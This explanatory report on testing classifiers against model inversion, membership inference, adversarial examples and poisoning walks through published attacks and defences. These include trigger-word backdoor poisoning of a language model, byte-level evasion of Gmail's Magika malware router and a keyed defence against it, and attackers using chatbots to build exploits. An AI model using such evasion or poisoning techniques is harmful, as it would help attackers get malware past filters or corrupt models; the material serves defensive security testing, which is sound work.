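The evidence for this account is incomplete, because neither team applied the other's correction. Ho and colleagues used published attacks, and Smith and colleagues judged reconstructions with neural networks trained to recognise faces. However, Smith and colleagues also used a separate face-recognition network to compute the distance between each reconstruction and the real photographs. For NegLS on FaceScrub, adapting the attack cut this distance from 1.217 to 0.796, about the same as for the undefended model under the standard attack (0.806), which suggests that the adapted attack produced better faces.

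Smith and colleagues describe a measured reconstruction rate as a lower bound on leakage, since a better attack could always find more. The rate is a lower bound only if the successes are genuine, and unlike with an adversarial example, someone has to judge whether a reconstruction resembles the original. The hospital should first adapt the attack to its own model, then have people use the reconstructions to pick each employee out of a line-up, as Fredrikson and colleagues did in 2015. The rate of correct guesses by chance is known for a line-up, and including lookalikes makes it harder for a reconstruction to pass by matching hair colour alone. An AI judge is a cheap alternative when there are too many images for people to check. Ho and colleagues paid about $21 for Gemini to assess 71,880 reconstructions.

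### Recovering actual training records

A reconstruction can show a recognisable face without copying a particular photograph. Li, Bai and colleagues (2025) note in *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks* that individual photographs can also reveal a person's hairstyles, accessories and expressions. In medicine, recovering one patient's scan would be a far more serious leak than producing a typical image of the disease.

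Wen and colleagues set stricter rules for this goal. The attacker must return as many images as there are in the training set. They may generate more and select from them, but can't use the real data to choose, because an attacker wouldn't have it. The measure of success should be numerical, give the same result every time, and reflect both how close the reconstructions are and how much of the training set they cover.

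The usual measures fail at least one of these requirements. Pixel-by-pixel similarity depends on which pairs of images the tester compares. A new model trained on the reconstructions can reach high accuracy even when they look nothing like the originals. A second classifier can assign more than 90% confidence to images that look like noise. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two collections of images as a whole, can conflict with similarity between individual images. Of two early attacks on CelebA, the one with the better FID (337 against 370, where lower is better) had a much worse score for structural similarity (0.023 against 0.346, where higher is better).

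Wen and colleagues propose reporting FID together with two measures based on individual images. For each reconstruction, they find the nearest training image of the same class. The average distance to these images measures closeness, and the share of training images that are nearest to at least one reconstruction measures coverage. Coverage means little by itself, because even the nearest image may be far away. With 1,000 training images, the oldest attack they tested had 100% coverage, but its reconstructions had almost no structural similarity to the originals.

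Li and colleagues combine closeness and coverage in a single score. Each training image scores 1/(d + c), where d is its distance from the reconstructions matched to it and c is a constant that keeps the score finite. An image with no match scores zero, and the attack's score is the average over the training set. Suppose there are four training photographs and c is 1. An attack that reconstructs each photograph once, at a distance of 1, scores 0.5. An attack that produces four near-copies of one photograph, each at a distance of 0.5, scores 0.17, although its images are closer on average.

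None of the ten attacks that Wen and colleagues tested reproduced a training set exactly. Li and colleagues found that even the most advanced attacks produced no matching reconstruction for many training images.

Small training sets seem to be at greater risk. Wen and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 CelebA images and asked GPT-4o which of six reconstructions, one from each size of training set, looked most like a given original. For the PLGMI attack, it chose the one from the smallest set 28.3% of the time and the one from the largest 7.6% of the time. Random choice would give 16.7%. FID, by contrast, improved from 128 to 85 as the training set grew. Larger sets give the attack a better general picture of faces but make any one photograph harder to recover. The pharmacy door, with perhaps a few badge photographs for each employee, is closer to the small end.

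In this experiment, the testers selected the reconstructions by comparing them with the originals, so the images were better than an attacker could have picked out. Similarity to a training photograph also doesn't prove that the attack recovered it, because any good likeness of a nurse will somewhat resemble her badge photograph. The hospital can check by comparing each reconstruction with other photographs of her that were taken under similar conditions but not used to train the model. If the reconstruction is no closer to the badge photograph than to those, the attack has revealed what she looks like but hasn't recovered the photograph.

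## How defending against one attack affects exposure to others

If a hospital uses adversarial training to protect its tuberculosis classifier from altered scans, the classifier may leak more about the patients in its training data. Training with differential privacy protects those patients but may make the classifier easier to fool. The size of these side effects, and sometimes their direction, depends on the model and the data.

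### Adversarial training and membership inference

Ordinary training fits a model to each training scan, while adversarial training fits it to every altered version of the scan within the perturbation budget. This gives each training scan more influence on the model. It also makes the model stable around the scans it trained on, but much of that stability doesn't carry over to new scans. An attacker can look for this difference to infer whether a scan was in the training data. In *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries*, for example, Xue, Sun and colleagues (2025) infer membership from the number of steps an attack needs to turn a record into an adversarial example.

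Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six defences on three image collections. Besides the usual confidence threshold, they used an attack that first runs PGD on the image and then applies a threshold to the model's confidence in the altered version. The table shows the better of the two attacks on CIFAR-10 models. Robust accuracy is for the budget used in training, or 8/255 for the ordinary model:

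| Training budget | Clean test accuracy | Robust accuracy on training images | Robust accuracy on test images | Membership inference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 0% | 0% | 57.4% |
| 2/255 | 93.7% | 99.99% | 82.2% | 66.5% |
| 4/255 | 91.2% | 99.9% | 70.0% | 72.4% |
| 8/255 | 87.3% | 96.1% | 46.6% | 75.7% |

At a budget of 8/255, the attack's advantage over guessing was about 3.5 times as large as for the ordinary model. The largest increase in the study was 4.5 times, for a face classifier trained with interval bound propagation.

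Much of the extra leakage from robust models seems to come from overfitting. The gap between training and test accuracy on unaltered images grew from 5 to 13 percentage points, and *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* (2024) also attributes the leakage to overfitting. The extra leakage disappeared where a defence kept the model from fitting its training data well. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, three certified defences left training accuracy at 90% or less. Membership inference against these models was right at most 52.7% of the time, compared with 57.1% for the ordinary model.

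Song and colleagues reported average accuracy, so their results don't show how many people an attacker could identify at a low false-positive rate. The hospital would have to run LiRA or RMIA on its own hardened model to find out.

Adversarial training can also reduce leakage. Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, proved this for a linear classifier with two classes. Features average μ in one class and −μ in the other, with standard deviation σ. He compared the loss gap, the average loss on new data minus that on training data. With μ = σ = 1 and five training examples, his formulas give a gap 5.6 times that of ordinary training at a budget of 0.5, and almost no gap at a budget of 2. But a budget of 2 can turn a typical example of one class into a typical example of the other, so no sensible defence would use it.

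His experiments are more relevant to a hospital. With only 200 to 500 CIFAR-10 training images and a perturbation budget of 8/255, robust networks resisted membership inference better than ordinary ones. With more data, leakage fell for both, but faster for the ordinary networks, so the robust ones then leaked more. A clinic with a few hundred scans might therefore gain some privacy from adversarial training, though any model trained on so few scans is likely to leak a lot.

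### Robust features and model inversion

Robust classifiers may be more vulnerable to model inversion because they rely on features that people can see. A non-robust feature, such as a very faint texture, can help a classifier recognise a nurse without showing what she looks like. A robust classifier has to use features that survive small changes, such as the shape of her eyes and jaw. An inversion attack that follows the model's gradients should therefore recover a better likeness from the robust classifier. Smith and colleagues produced images of these gradients, and those from adversarially trained models showed clear outlines of eyes, noses and mouths.

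Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, argue that this explains why several inversion defences work. The defences' designers had aimed to reduce how much information a model retains about its training images. To test whether retaining less information protects privacy, the team deleted 97.8% of the pixels in every training image before training. The standard attack still produced faces that the usual second classifier recognised 59.2% of the time, compared with 63.4% for an undefended model of similar accuracy trained on the full images. The attack failed on a network they trained to memorise faces with shuffled names, but this is weaker evidence because each "person" in the shuffled data was a random mixture of people, so the attack had no single face to find.

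They then measured the robustness of 18 face classifiers. Some had no defence, and the others used BiDO, TL-DMI or MID, which limits the information that inner layers carry about the input. These are the results for one network design on FaceScrub, along with NegLS, which the team left out of the main analysis:

| Defence | Successful reconstructions | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L∞ budget of 0.0005 |
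|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 95.8% | 89.9% |
| BiDO | 78.0% | 92.8% | 84.7% |
| MID | 39.1% | 95.0% | 77.0% |
| TL-DMI | 19.0% | 91.1% | 0.0% |
| NegLS | 16.0% | 90.6% | 76.9% |

Torp and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts the reconstruction rate from clean accuracy and from robust accuracy at budgets of 0.0025, 0.0005 and 0.00001. Its pseudo-R-squared, a measure of fit for which 1 is perfect, was 0.952, and its predictions were off by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

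The fit is very close, but the team estimated five coefficients from 18 models and measured the fit on the same models. The equation also compares models that are all easy to fool. Every model had a robust accuracy of zero at 8/255, so the team used perturbation budgets smaller than one step on a 256-level grey scale.

### Testing the relationship on other models

The original analysis excluded NegLS and three other defences because they interfere with the gradients that inversion attacks follow. Smith and colleagues applied the published equation to 32 models that included these defences, one more inversion defence, adversarial training, and MixUp, which trains on blends of two images. The equation's pseudo-R-squared fell to 0.317.

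They suspected that the standard tests were measuring leakage badly. They therefore refitted the equation on 16 models, either undefended or with one of the original three defences, and tested it on the same 32 others. They also tried the adapted attacks from the previous section and an adversarially trained judge:

| Equation | Attack | Judge | Pseudo-R-squared on the 32 models | Typical error, in percentage points |
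|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | Standard | Usual | 0.317 | 34.3 |
| Refitted | Standard | Usual | 0.598 | 28.1 |
| Refitted | Strongest of standard and adapted | Usual | 0.655 | 20.5 |
| Refitted | Standard | Adversarially trained | 0.701 | 16.4 |
| Refitted | Strongest of standard and adapted | Adversarially trained | 0.740 | 15.6 |

Refitting alone accounts for about two-thirds of the rise from 0.317 to 0.740, so the effect of better measurement should be judged by the rise from 0.598 to 0.740. That is still a real improvement for models the equation had never seen, and the typical error fell by almost half.

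Some of this improvement may come from the choice of judge. Eight of the 32 models had gone through adversarial training, and the equation predicts high leakage for them because they are very robust. The adversarially trained judge gives these models much higher scores, but part of the increase could be inflation, as the previous section explained.

The coefficients also change a lot. In the original equation, higher robust accuracy at the smallest budget predicts more leakage, but in all four refitted versions it predicts less. Robust accuracy at that budget is usually almost the same as clean accuracy, so the regression can't separate their effects well. Torp and colleagues used their coefficients to estimate that, at a budget of 0.0005, each percentage point less leakage goes with 5.4 points less robust accuracy. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 58.3, which is too wide for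 a hospital to plan around.

### Does robustness cause the leak?

Torp and colleagues tested this in an experiment with anti-adversarial training, which gives better evidence than a correlation across defences. The correlation can't answer the question because each defence changes many things about a model at once. During training, they altered each image slightly so that the network would identify it as a different person, then trained the network to give that identity. This teaches the network to rely on non-robust features, while an ordinary loss on the unaltered images keeps it accurate. They trained ten networks, randomly choosing five to receive this treatment. The reconstruction rate was 6.5% for those five and 84% for the others.

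Since the treatment was random, it must have caused the drop. The drop also doesn't seem to depend on the standard attack's settings. When Smith and colleagues adapted the attack to a model trained this way, the attack's success rate stayed at 5.8% on FaceScrub and rose only from 4.9% to 5.5% on CelebA.

Why the treatment works is less certain. It may remove visible features from the model, or it may leave them there but make the gradients useless for finding them. Both teams used gradient-based attacks, which can't easily distinguish between these explanations. An attack that uses only the model's outputs would be a good test.

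The experiment also made networks less robust, while the hospital wants to know what happens when it makes one more robust. The direct evidence on that is the comparison in the previous section, where the two judges disagreed about whether adversarial training increases leakage. Making a face classifier more robust could plausibly let an attacker reconstruct a better likeness, but this is unproven.

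### What private training does to accuracy and robustness

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) says that models trained with DP-SGD, the usual method of private training, tend to be less robust. It attributes this to the method's gradient limits and added noise, which slow down learning and leave decision boundaries less smooth.

The linear tuberculosis model shows how noise could help an attacker. It has 10,000 weights of 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move its score by 3.14. Suppose private training adds a random error to each weight, with a standard deviation of 0.03. On an ordinary scan, most of these errors cancel, and they shift the score by only about 0.6 if pixels typically differ from mid-grey by 0.2. But an attacker can choose whether to brighten or darken each pixel based on the sign of its new weight, and can now move the score by about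 7.9.

In *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, Xu and Chen (2026) make a similar argument for a small neural network. They prove an upper limit on its loss under attack, and this limit rises with the amount of noise. A higher limit doesn't prove that the loss is higher, but more noise did increase the loss for some groups in their experiments on artificial data.

Their results on real images are harder to interpret. With a privacy budget of ε = 3 and an L∞ perturbation budget of 4/255, they report:

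| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 97% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58% | 3% |

The 3% robust accuracy doesn't show that private training made the models vulnerable. The table has no models trained without privacy for comparison, and ordinary CIFAR-10 networks also have almost no robust accuracy at common perturbation budgets. The loss of clean accuracy is clearer, since ordinary networks reach about 95% on CIFAR-10.

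Starting from a model pretrained on public data can reduce that loss, provided the public data is similar enough. Xu and Chen pretrained a ResNet on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, then used private training to adapt it to other images from the same collection. The model reached 91% accuracy, but only 43% when they rotated the private images by 45 degrees. A hospital that pretrains on public X-rays should therefore check that they resemble its own. It should also check accuracy for rare conditions separately, because the theory predicts that the noise reduces accuracy more for small groups and for examples with weak features.

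Private training can reduce accuracy much less when the model is large and pretrained. In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) adapted a language model with three billion parameters to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The model was 95.8% accurate without private training. Private training lowered its accuracy by at most 2.0 percentage points at ε = 8 and at most 7.6 points at ε = 1.

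### Rerunning the tests after adding a defence

*Amulet* is a software library for testing defences against attacks they weren't designed to stop. The results so far don't follow a simple rule. Adversarial training had no consistent effect on attribute inference, but on CIFAR-10, stronger adversarial training made it easier to build a copy of the model that gave the same answers, including the wrong ones.

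Private training sometimes helped against poisoning. Waheed and colleagues planted a trigger word in some of the film reviews so that the model would give the attacker's chosen label whenever the word appeared. With 67 poisoned reviews out of about 67,000, private training at ε = 1 cut the attack's success rate from 98.9% to 2.0%. With 3,367 poisoned reviews and the same defence, the attack succeeded 98.6% of the time. The privacy guarantee covers single records, so the protection weakens as the number of poisoned records grows. Waheed and colleagues conclude that the size and direction of such effects "cannot be read off from any single study".

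The hospital should therefore rerun every relevant attack on the final model whenever it adds a defence or changes a defence's strength. Some of the tests need to change as well:

- After adversarial training, membership inference should include an attack that uses the model's confidence on altered scans, because this was usually the stronger attack on robust models.
- After private training, the hospital should repeat the adversarial-example tests and compare the results with those of the same network trained without privacy. Otherwise it can't tell what the private training changed.
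- After adding an inversion defence, it should test adversarial examples at very small budgets as well as the usual one. At 8/255, the undefended face classifier and the one with TL-DMI both scored zero. At 0.0005, the first kept 89.9% accuracy and the second still scored zero.

Adversarial training creates altered copies of each patient's scan. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* warns that developers who also use differential privacy have to count these copies when they calculate the privacy budget. Otherwise, the reported ε could be too low, and the hospital would be relying on a stronger privacy guarantee than it has.

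## Choosing the attacks to test for a given deployment

A hospital can't run every attack at every budget, so it has to work out which ones somebody might use against its model. Research papers are only a partial guide, because most measure accuracy under small changes to test images, and *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) points out that it is unclear how this threat model applies to deployed systems.

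### Five questions

OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a security guide from a non-profit organisation, has a general procedure for selecting threats: identify the risks, estimate how likely and how damaging each one is, and decide what to do about it. For a classifier, five questions do most of this work:

1. What harm could an attack do? With the tuberculosis model, it could clear a patient who has the disease, or reveal who attended the clinic.
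2. Who would gain from it? A visa applicant might want a clean result, and an employer might want to know about a job applicant's health.
3. What can that person touch? They may control the input, see the outputs, hold the model's weights (its trained parameters) or be able to alter the training data.
4. What cheaper route do they have to the same goal?
5. What would a failure cost, and who would bear the cost?

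The class of attack to test depends on the harm of concern. Adversarial examples test whether an attacker can cause wrong decisions, while membership inference and model inversion test whether an attacker can expose patients' data. The access each test assumes should match the access a real attacker would have. How much effort a test deserves depends on how harmful a failure would be and whether the attacker has easier ways to cause the same harm.

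People testing a model can easily overlook easier ways to get a false result. Suppose a hospital expects 20 people a year to send a healthy friend to be X-rayed in their place, with half succeeding, and one person a year to alter an image file, with a 90% chance of success. Checking identity at the X-ray desk could prevent up to ten false results a year, while a perfectly robust model would prevent an average of 0.9. These numbers are guesses, as they would be in a real hospital, but the gap is wide enough that the hospital should start with the identity check.

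### What outsiders can reach

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who build AI systems in industry. They asked what third parties could access, and compared the answers with what each attack requires:

| What third parties can reach | Attack this makes possible | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
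| Inputs, but not weights | Black-box adversarial examples | 34.6% |
| Inputs and weights | White-box adversarial examples | 4.1% |
| Inputs and outputs | Membership inference | 37.3% |
| Inputs and outputs | Model extraction | 35.3% |
| Weights | Property inference | 4.8% |
| Training data | Poisoning | 6.6% |

The team didn't count model inversion separately, but it takes at least as much access as membership inference, and often the weights too.

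These shares count systems that an outsider could attack in principle, whether or not the attack would succeed. They may be too low, because respondents could report only the access they knew about, and about a quarter of them skipped at least one of the questions on access.

About 37% of respondents allowed outsiders no queries, 16% allowed fewer than 100, 13% set a limit of 100 or more, and 16% set no limit. Of 11 black-box attacks in a review that Grosse and colleagues used for comparison, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries and only two needed fewer. A limit below 100 would therefore stop most of these attacks, unless the attacker can open more accounts. But limits are easy to change, and Grosse and colleagues advise against relying on them in a security assessment. A tester could run the attack once with the current limit and once without it, to show how much of the protection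 depends on the limit.

### The Gmail malware filter

Gmail checks attachments in stages. A fast check first looks for signs of known malware. Software called a router then identifies the file's type and sends it to a scanner built for that type, such as a PDF scanner. One of Gmail's routers was Magika, a neural network that Google had open-sourced with the same weights it used in Gmail.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an attacker could make Magika send malware to the wrong scanner, and so avoid having to fool the scanner designed to catch it. The researchers worked at Google and Google DeepMind and had Gmail's permission.

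A test of Magika used 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 file types it recognised. When altered files did not have to open, changing five bytes was enough to fool Magika 90% of the time. The test then covered seven common formats and allowed only changes that kept the file valid and working. Reaching the same success rate took 13 bytes, and the attack always succeeded when there was no limit on the number of bytes.

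The 90% figure applies only to the router. To test the whole filter, the team sent one altered malicious PDF through Gmail to another of their own accounts, and Gmail delivered it. The file also had to get past Gmail's other file-type checks, and the way it did so could make some recipients' computers less likely to open it. One delivery shows that the attack was possible, but not how often it would work.

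The team then tested two defences. Retraining the network from a different random start and keeping the new weights private cut the success rate to 35% for an attacker who had one substitute model and changed ten bytes. Attackers who trained more substitutes recovered most of their earlier success rate. Adversarial training against ten-byte changes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes lowered it to below 90%. Attacks that changed more bytes than the training had covered still succeeded nearly every time.

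The final defence scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the network reads them, using one round of AES, a standard encryption method. The network learns to classify scrambled files, and an attacker who doesn't know the key can't train a close substitute. Even an attacker with 512 substitute models had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google has deployed this defence in Gmail.

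The attacker who needed 13 bytes before the defence had the production weights, while the one who needed 50 afterwards had only substitutes. Part of the improvement therefore comes from no longer publishing the production weights. Nasr and colleagues say that someone with full access to the system, including the key, could still fool the defended model, as could an attacker who queries it directly with a large enough budget.

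The number of changed bytes is an imperfect measure of a malware detector's robustness. For a photograph, a small perturbation budget helps keep the correct answer the same and prevent people from noticing the change. Neither reason applies to malware, because a file that still does harm after 1,000 changed bytes is still malware, and nobody looks at the bytes. An attacker therefore has little reason to stop at 13 or even 50.

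The count of 13 bytes can also make the change seem smaller than it was. Thirteen bytes is negligible in a file of several megabytes, but Magika took only 1,536 bytes of each file as input, so the attacker changed 0.8% of that input. Nasr and colleagues still find the count useful for comparing defences and as a rough guide to difficulty. A better measure for the owner of a mail filter would be the time and money an attacker needs to get working malware delivered.

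### When to test with full access

White-box testing can be the right choice even if no outsider has the weights. In the Gmail tests, attackers who lacked the weights but had enough substitute models did almost as well against a privately retrained network as attackers with the weights had done against the original. Weights can also leak, or be partly public from the start. In the survey of 271 practitioners, 48% said they fine-tuned models from third parties. If the hospital built its classifier on a public model, anyone can download most of what a white-box attacker needs.

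Full access also makes the test more informative. A black-box attack may fail only because it ran out of queries, but if a strong white-box attack finds nothing within the budget, an attacker who knows less is unlikely to do better. For membership inference, the closest equivalent is audit mode.

But a white-box test alone can make a useful defence look worthless. A tester with the key could still fool Gmail's defended router, although the defence makes the attack much harder for anyone without the key. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that defences against attackers with limited knowledge have value because such attackers are more common. When a defence depends on a secret, the owner should report one result for an attacker who knows it and another for one who doesn't. They should also plan for a leak. Replacing the key in Gmail's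 defence would require retraining the network.

### Do real attackers use these methods?

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident caused by an adversarial example. They also studied phishing pages on which a commercial detector had given uncertain results, about 9,000 in July 2022 alone. Most produced uncertain results because they were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, the team found tricks known for decades. The cropped, masked and blurred pages described earlier come from this study.

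Attackers may also get too little feedback to use the methods in research papers. Facebook's spam filter has four layers, and the first ones are meant to block attacks that rely on many attempts. Spammers don't see the result immediately and may never learn that a model was involved. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) similarly argues that outsiders can't see whether an intrusion detection system has raised an alarm, so they can't use its output to improve an attack. They can only make changes blindly, which gives inconsistent results, or use transfer attacks.

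Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) found in *SpacePhish* that realistic, inexpensive changes to phishing pages reduced detectors' performance by 3% to 10%, although some detectors were immune to the most realistic changes.

An attack takes people's time, which research papers rarely count. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted theirs last. Both teams relied only on what they knew about phishing. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, only three gave any cost in money.

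An earlier survey also found few attacks on models. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems, and 24 said yes. Only five described an attack on a model, three of them evasion and two poisoning. Two of the three evasion cases were recognition errors by self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. One of the poisoning cases required no mathematics, because staff who feared for their jobs had stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data.

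One objection to this evidence is that most attacks go unreported, because a successful adversarial example looks like an ordinary mistake and the victim may never know an attack took place. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this. They say that real attackers may well compute gradients but that nobody can prove it yet, and they call for forensic methods that could. Later papers often repeat their finding, but these citations add no new evidence about what attackers do. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), for example, cites it to argue that gradient attacks are impractical against intrusion detectors.

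Newer surveys of companies report more attacks. According to IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, 13% of breached organisations had a security incident involving an AI model or application that led to a breach. Of these, 24% reported model inversion and 21% evasion, or about 3% of all breached organisations for each. Another 8% of breached organisations didn't know whether AI had been involved. IBM (2026) studied 602 breached organisations and found that more than 20% had a breach targeting AI models or applications.

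These figures are weak evidence about the attacks in this field, because the organisations classified their own incidents and the studies cover all kinds of AI applications, including chatbots. IBM's *AI-powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) defines model inversion as inferring or reconstructing sensitive training data from a model's outputs. A company could apply that label to a chatbot that repeats a customer's details, though this is very different from reconstructing a face from a classifier. It is also hard to see how so many companies could have detected real model inversion, since the attacker's queries can look like normal use.

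The findings about causes in IBM's 2026 study are more useful. The most common causes of breaches targeting AI were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins and badly configured cloud services (27% each). Of the organisations with such a breach, 92% lacked proper access controls for their AI. A hospital should fix these problems before it pays for a test that uses an elaborate attack on its classifier.

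The other reply is that automation makes sophisticated attacks cheaper. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature, not optimising an adversarial example. AI agents can now do much of that engineering, as their cheap attacks on published defences showed. Criminals already use AI for other attacks. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* describes a breach of Mexican government agencies in which the attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to automate reconnaissance and develop exploits.

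Automation also makes phishing and ordinary hacking easier, though, and attackers will choose the route that takes the least effort. Gradient attacks will become common only if the effort they require falls faster than that of the alternatives, or if defenders block the easier routes. They have probably been rare so far, but we can't tell from the records how rare, and their past frequency doesn't reliably predict their future frequency when the effort required is changing this quickly. Testers should begin with the crude changes that attackers are known to use. They should still run gradient attacks on any model whose input an outsider controls, because running a standard suite takes little effort.

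### Three deployments

The table applies the five questions to three systems:

| | Email malware filter | Hospital tuberculosis model behind a login | Traffic-sign reader in a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Malware reaches an inbox | Someone learns that a patient attended the clinic, or an infectious patient gets a clean result | The car misses a stop sign or misreads a speed limit |
| Who gains | Criminals, who can try again every day | An employer or acquaintance; a visa applicant | Vandals, or someone who wants a crash |
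| What they can touch | The whole file; they can also see whether it arrives | Scans and scores, if they have a login | The sign and its surroundings |
| Cheaper route | Sending a link instead of a file | Stealing a login that opens patient records; sending a friend to be X-rayed | Removing, covering or replacing the sign |
| Cost of a failure | Small per email, but one method can work on thousands | Severe for one person and hard to undo | Possible injury or death within seconds |
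| Test first | Working malware against the whole filter, with simple changes and then with transfer and white-box attacks | Membership inference at a low false-positive rate, with results for the most exposed patients | Stickers and printed patterns from many angles and in different light, along with dirt and partial covering |
| Leave out | Limits on how visible a change is; membership inference, if the training files are public | Model inversion; printed patterns | Tiny changes to the camera's digital image; membership inference and model inversion |

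For the email filter, the tester should count an attack as successful only if the file reaches the inbox and still does harm when opened. White-box tests on each model in the filter are still worthwhile because they show which model is weakest. If the company trains the filter on customers' private attachments, the tester should also test for membership inference.

Because the hospital's model is behind a login, the privacy risk depends on who has an account. Phishing was again the most common way into breached organisations, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). But an attacker who steals a doctor's password can probably open the patient records, so they don't need membership inference. Membership inference matters more for people who can use the model but can't see the records, such as doctors at partner clinics. If nobody has that kind of access, the hospital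 can give this test less effort.

Adversarial examples come next for the hospital, and their priority depends on how scans reach the model. If the X-ray machine sends them directly, a visa applicant never handles the file. If patients can bring scans from elsewhere on a disc, they can alter them first, so the hospital should run white-box tests with small perturbation budgets. The hospital can skip model inversion tests for this model, but not for the face classifier on the pharmacy door.

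A perturbation meant to fool the traffic-sign reader has to still work after the car's camera captures it. In slides for security practitioners, Hammel shows an altered image of a stop sign that a classifier labelled as a 50 speed limit with 99.9% confidence. Given a smartphone photograph of the same altered image, the classifier recognised a stop sign with 97.6% confidence. An attacker who could change the camera's digital image directly would already have access to the car's electronics and could probably do worse things with that access.

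The manufacturer should still use white-box access to design the stickers and printed patterns. An attacker can buy the same car and study it for months, and a pattern designed without gradients might miss the worst case. The same test should include covered and replaced signs because they are easier for a vandal to produce and just as dangerous. No classifier can read a sign that someone has removed, so the car needs another source of information, such as a map. The rest of the car determines whether a misread sign leads to a dangerous manoeuvre, and testers have measured this on commercial vehicles.

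Owners need to answer the five questions again whenever access changes. If the hospital let patients upload scans from home, anyone could alter a file before submitting it, and adversarial examples would move to the top of its list. If it published the model's weights for other researchers, as Google did with Magika, outsiders could then carry out white-box attacks.

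## Setting thresholds for passing a test

Whoever writes a requirement such as "robust accuracy of at least 60%" has to choose the perturbation budget, how much effort the attacker may use, the metric, and the acceptable failure rate. Changing any of these can turn a fail into a pass.

In the earlier example with ten tuberculosis scans, the model had a robust accuracy of 70% with a budget of 4/255 and 50% with a budget of 8/255, so it would meet the 60% requirement only at the smaller budget. A stronger attack would have lowered robust accuracy at 8/255 from 50% to 40%. The result also depends on the metric. At 8/255, the model would fail the 60% requirement but pass a rule that attacks may succeed at most 40% of the time, because its attack success rate was 37.5%, even though the two rules sound equivalent.

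### Where 8/255 came from

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues gave a reason for very small budgets. Most digital photographs store each colour value as one of 256 levels, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range. A classifier shouldn't give different answers to two images that differ by less than the file format can record. This supports a budget of about 1/255.

The larger figure of 8/255 is mostly a convention. Mądry and colleagues used it for CIFAR-10 in 2017, and 0.3, or about 77/255, for handwritten digits. They were studying how to train robust networks and had no particular system to protect. Later papers kept the same budgets so their results would be comparable, and RobustBench adopted 8/255 for its CIFAR leaderboards. It works well as a benchmark because the change is faint on a small photograph but large enough to reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to zero.

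A perturbation budget of 8/255 of the pixel range is hard to justify for a chest X-ray. Many X-ray detectors record at least 4,096 grey levels, and 8/255 of 4,096 is about 128 levels. Radiologists also stretch part of the range across the whole screen to see faint structures. If they stretch a quarter of it, a change of 8/255 appears as 32/255, which they would probably notice. A faint lesion may differ from the surrounding tissue by less than 8/255, so an attacker could erase it without exceeding the budget.

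The 8/255 limit is even less meaningful for a loan application. If the developer scales every column from 0 to 1, 8/255 is about 3% of each column's range. The attacker can then change the stated income by about £6,300 if incomes range from £0 to £200,000, and the age by just over two years if ages range from 18 to 90. They can't change a yes-or-no field at all, although lying about a previous default might be the attack that matters most.

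### Deriving a budget for one system

The hospital could start by measuring its scanner's noise. It X-rays a test object twice without moving it and compares the images pixel by pixel. Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 2.8/255. Both images contain noise, so the noise in each has a standard deviation of (2.8/255)/√2, or about 2/255. A budget of three standard deviations, 6/255, covers 99.7% of the changes that noise makes to a single pixel.

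This gives a minimum for each pixel, since an attacker who edits the file can make any change. The test is also more demanding than it sounds, because noise would almost never move every pixel by 6/255 in the most harmful direction.

Radiologists can help set a maximum budget. The hospital shows them unaltered scans mixed with scans altered at budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. The maximum is the largest budget at which they change their reading no more often than when they read the same scan twice. Above that, the alteration may have changed the correct answer. The altered scans should include deliberate attempts to hide lesions as well as the patterns that fool the model. If the maximum is smaller than the scanner's noise, the L∞ distance is probably the wrong measure for this task.

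A budget in money suits the loan application better. The tester lists the edits an applicant could make and what each would cost. Changing the stated purpose of the loan might be free, a forged payslip might cost £100, and borrowing a deposit for a month to improve a bank statement might cost £2,000. If a fraudulent applicant could gain at most £1,500, the test should allow every combination of edits that costs £1,500 or less. These prices would be rough, but a fraud investigator could estimate them much better than anyone could estimate the right ε.

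### What the rules require

Regulators have so far not set numerical thresholds. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". It lists adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks among the threats that providers must address "where appropriate". Providers must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't explicitly require them to declare its robust accuracy.

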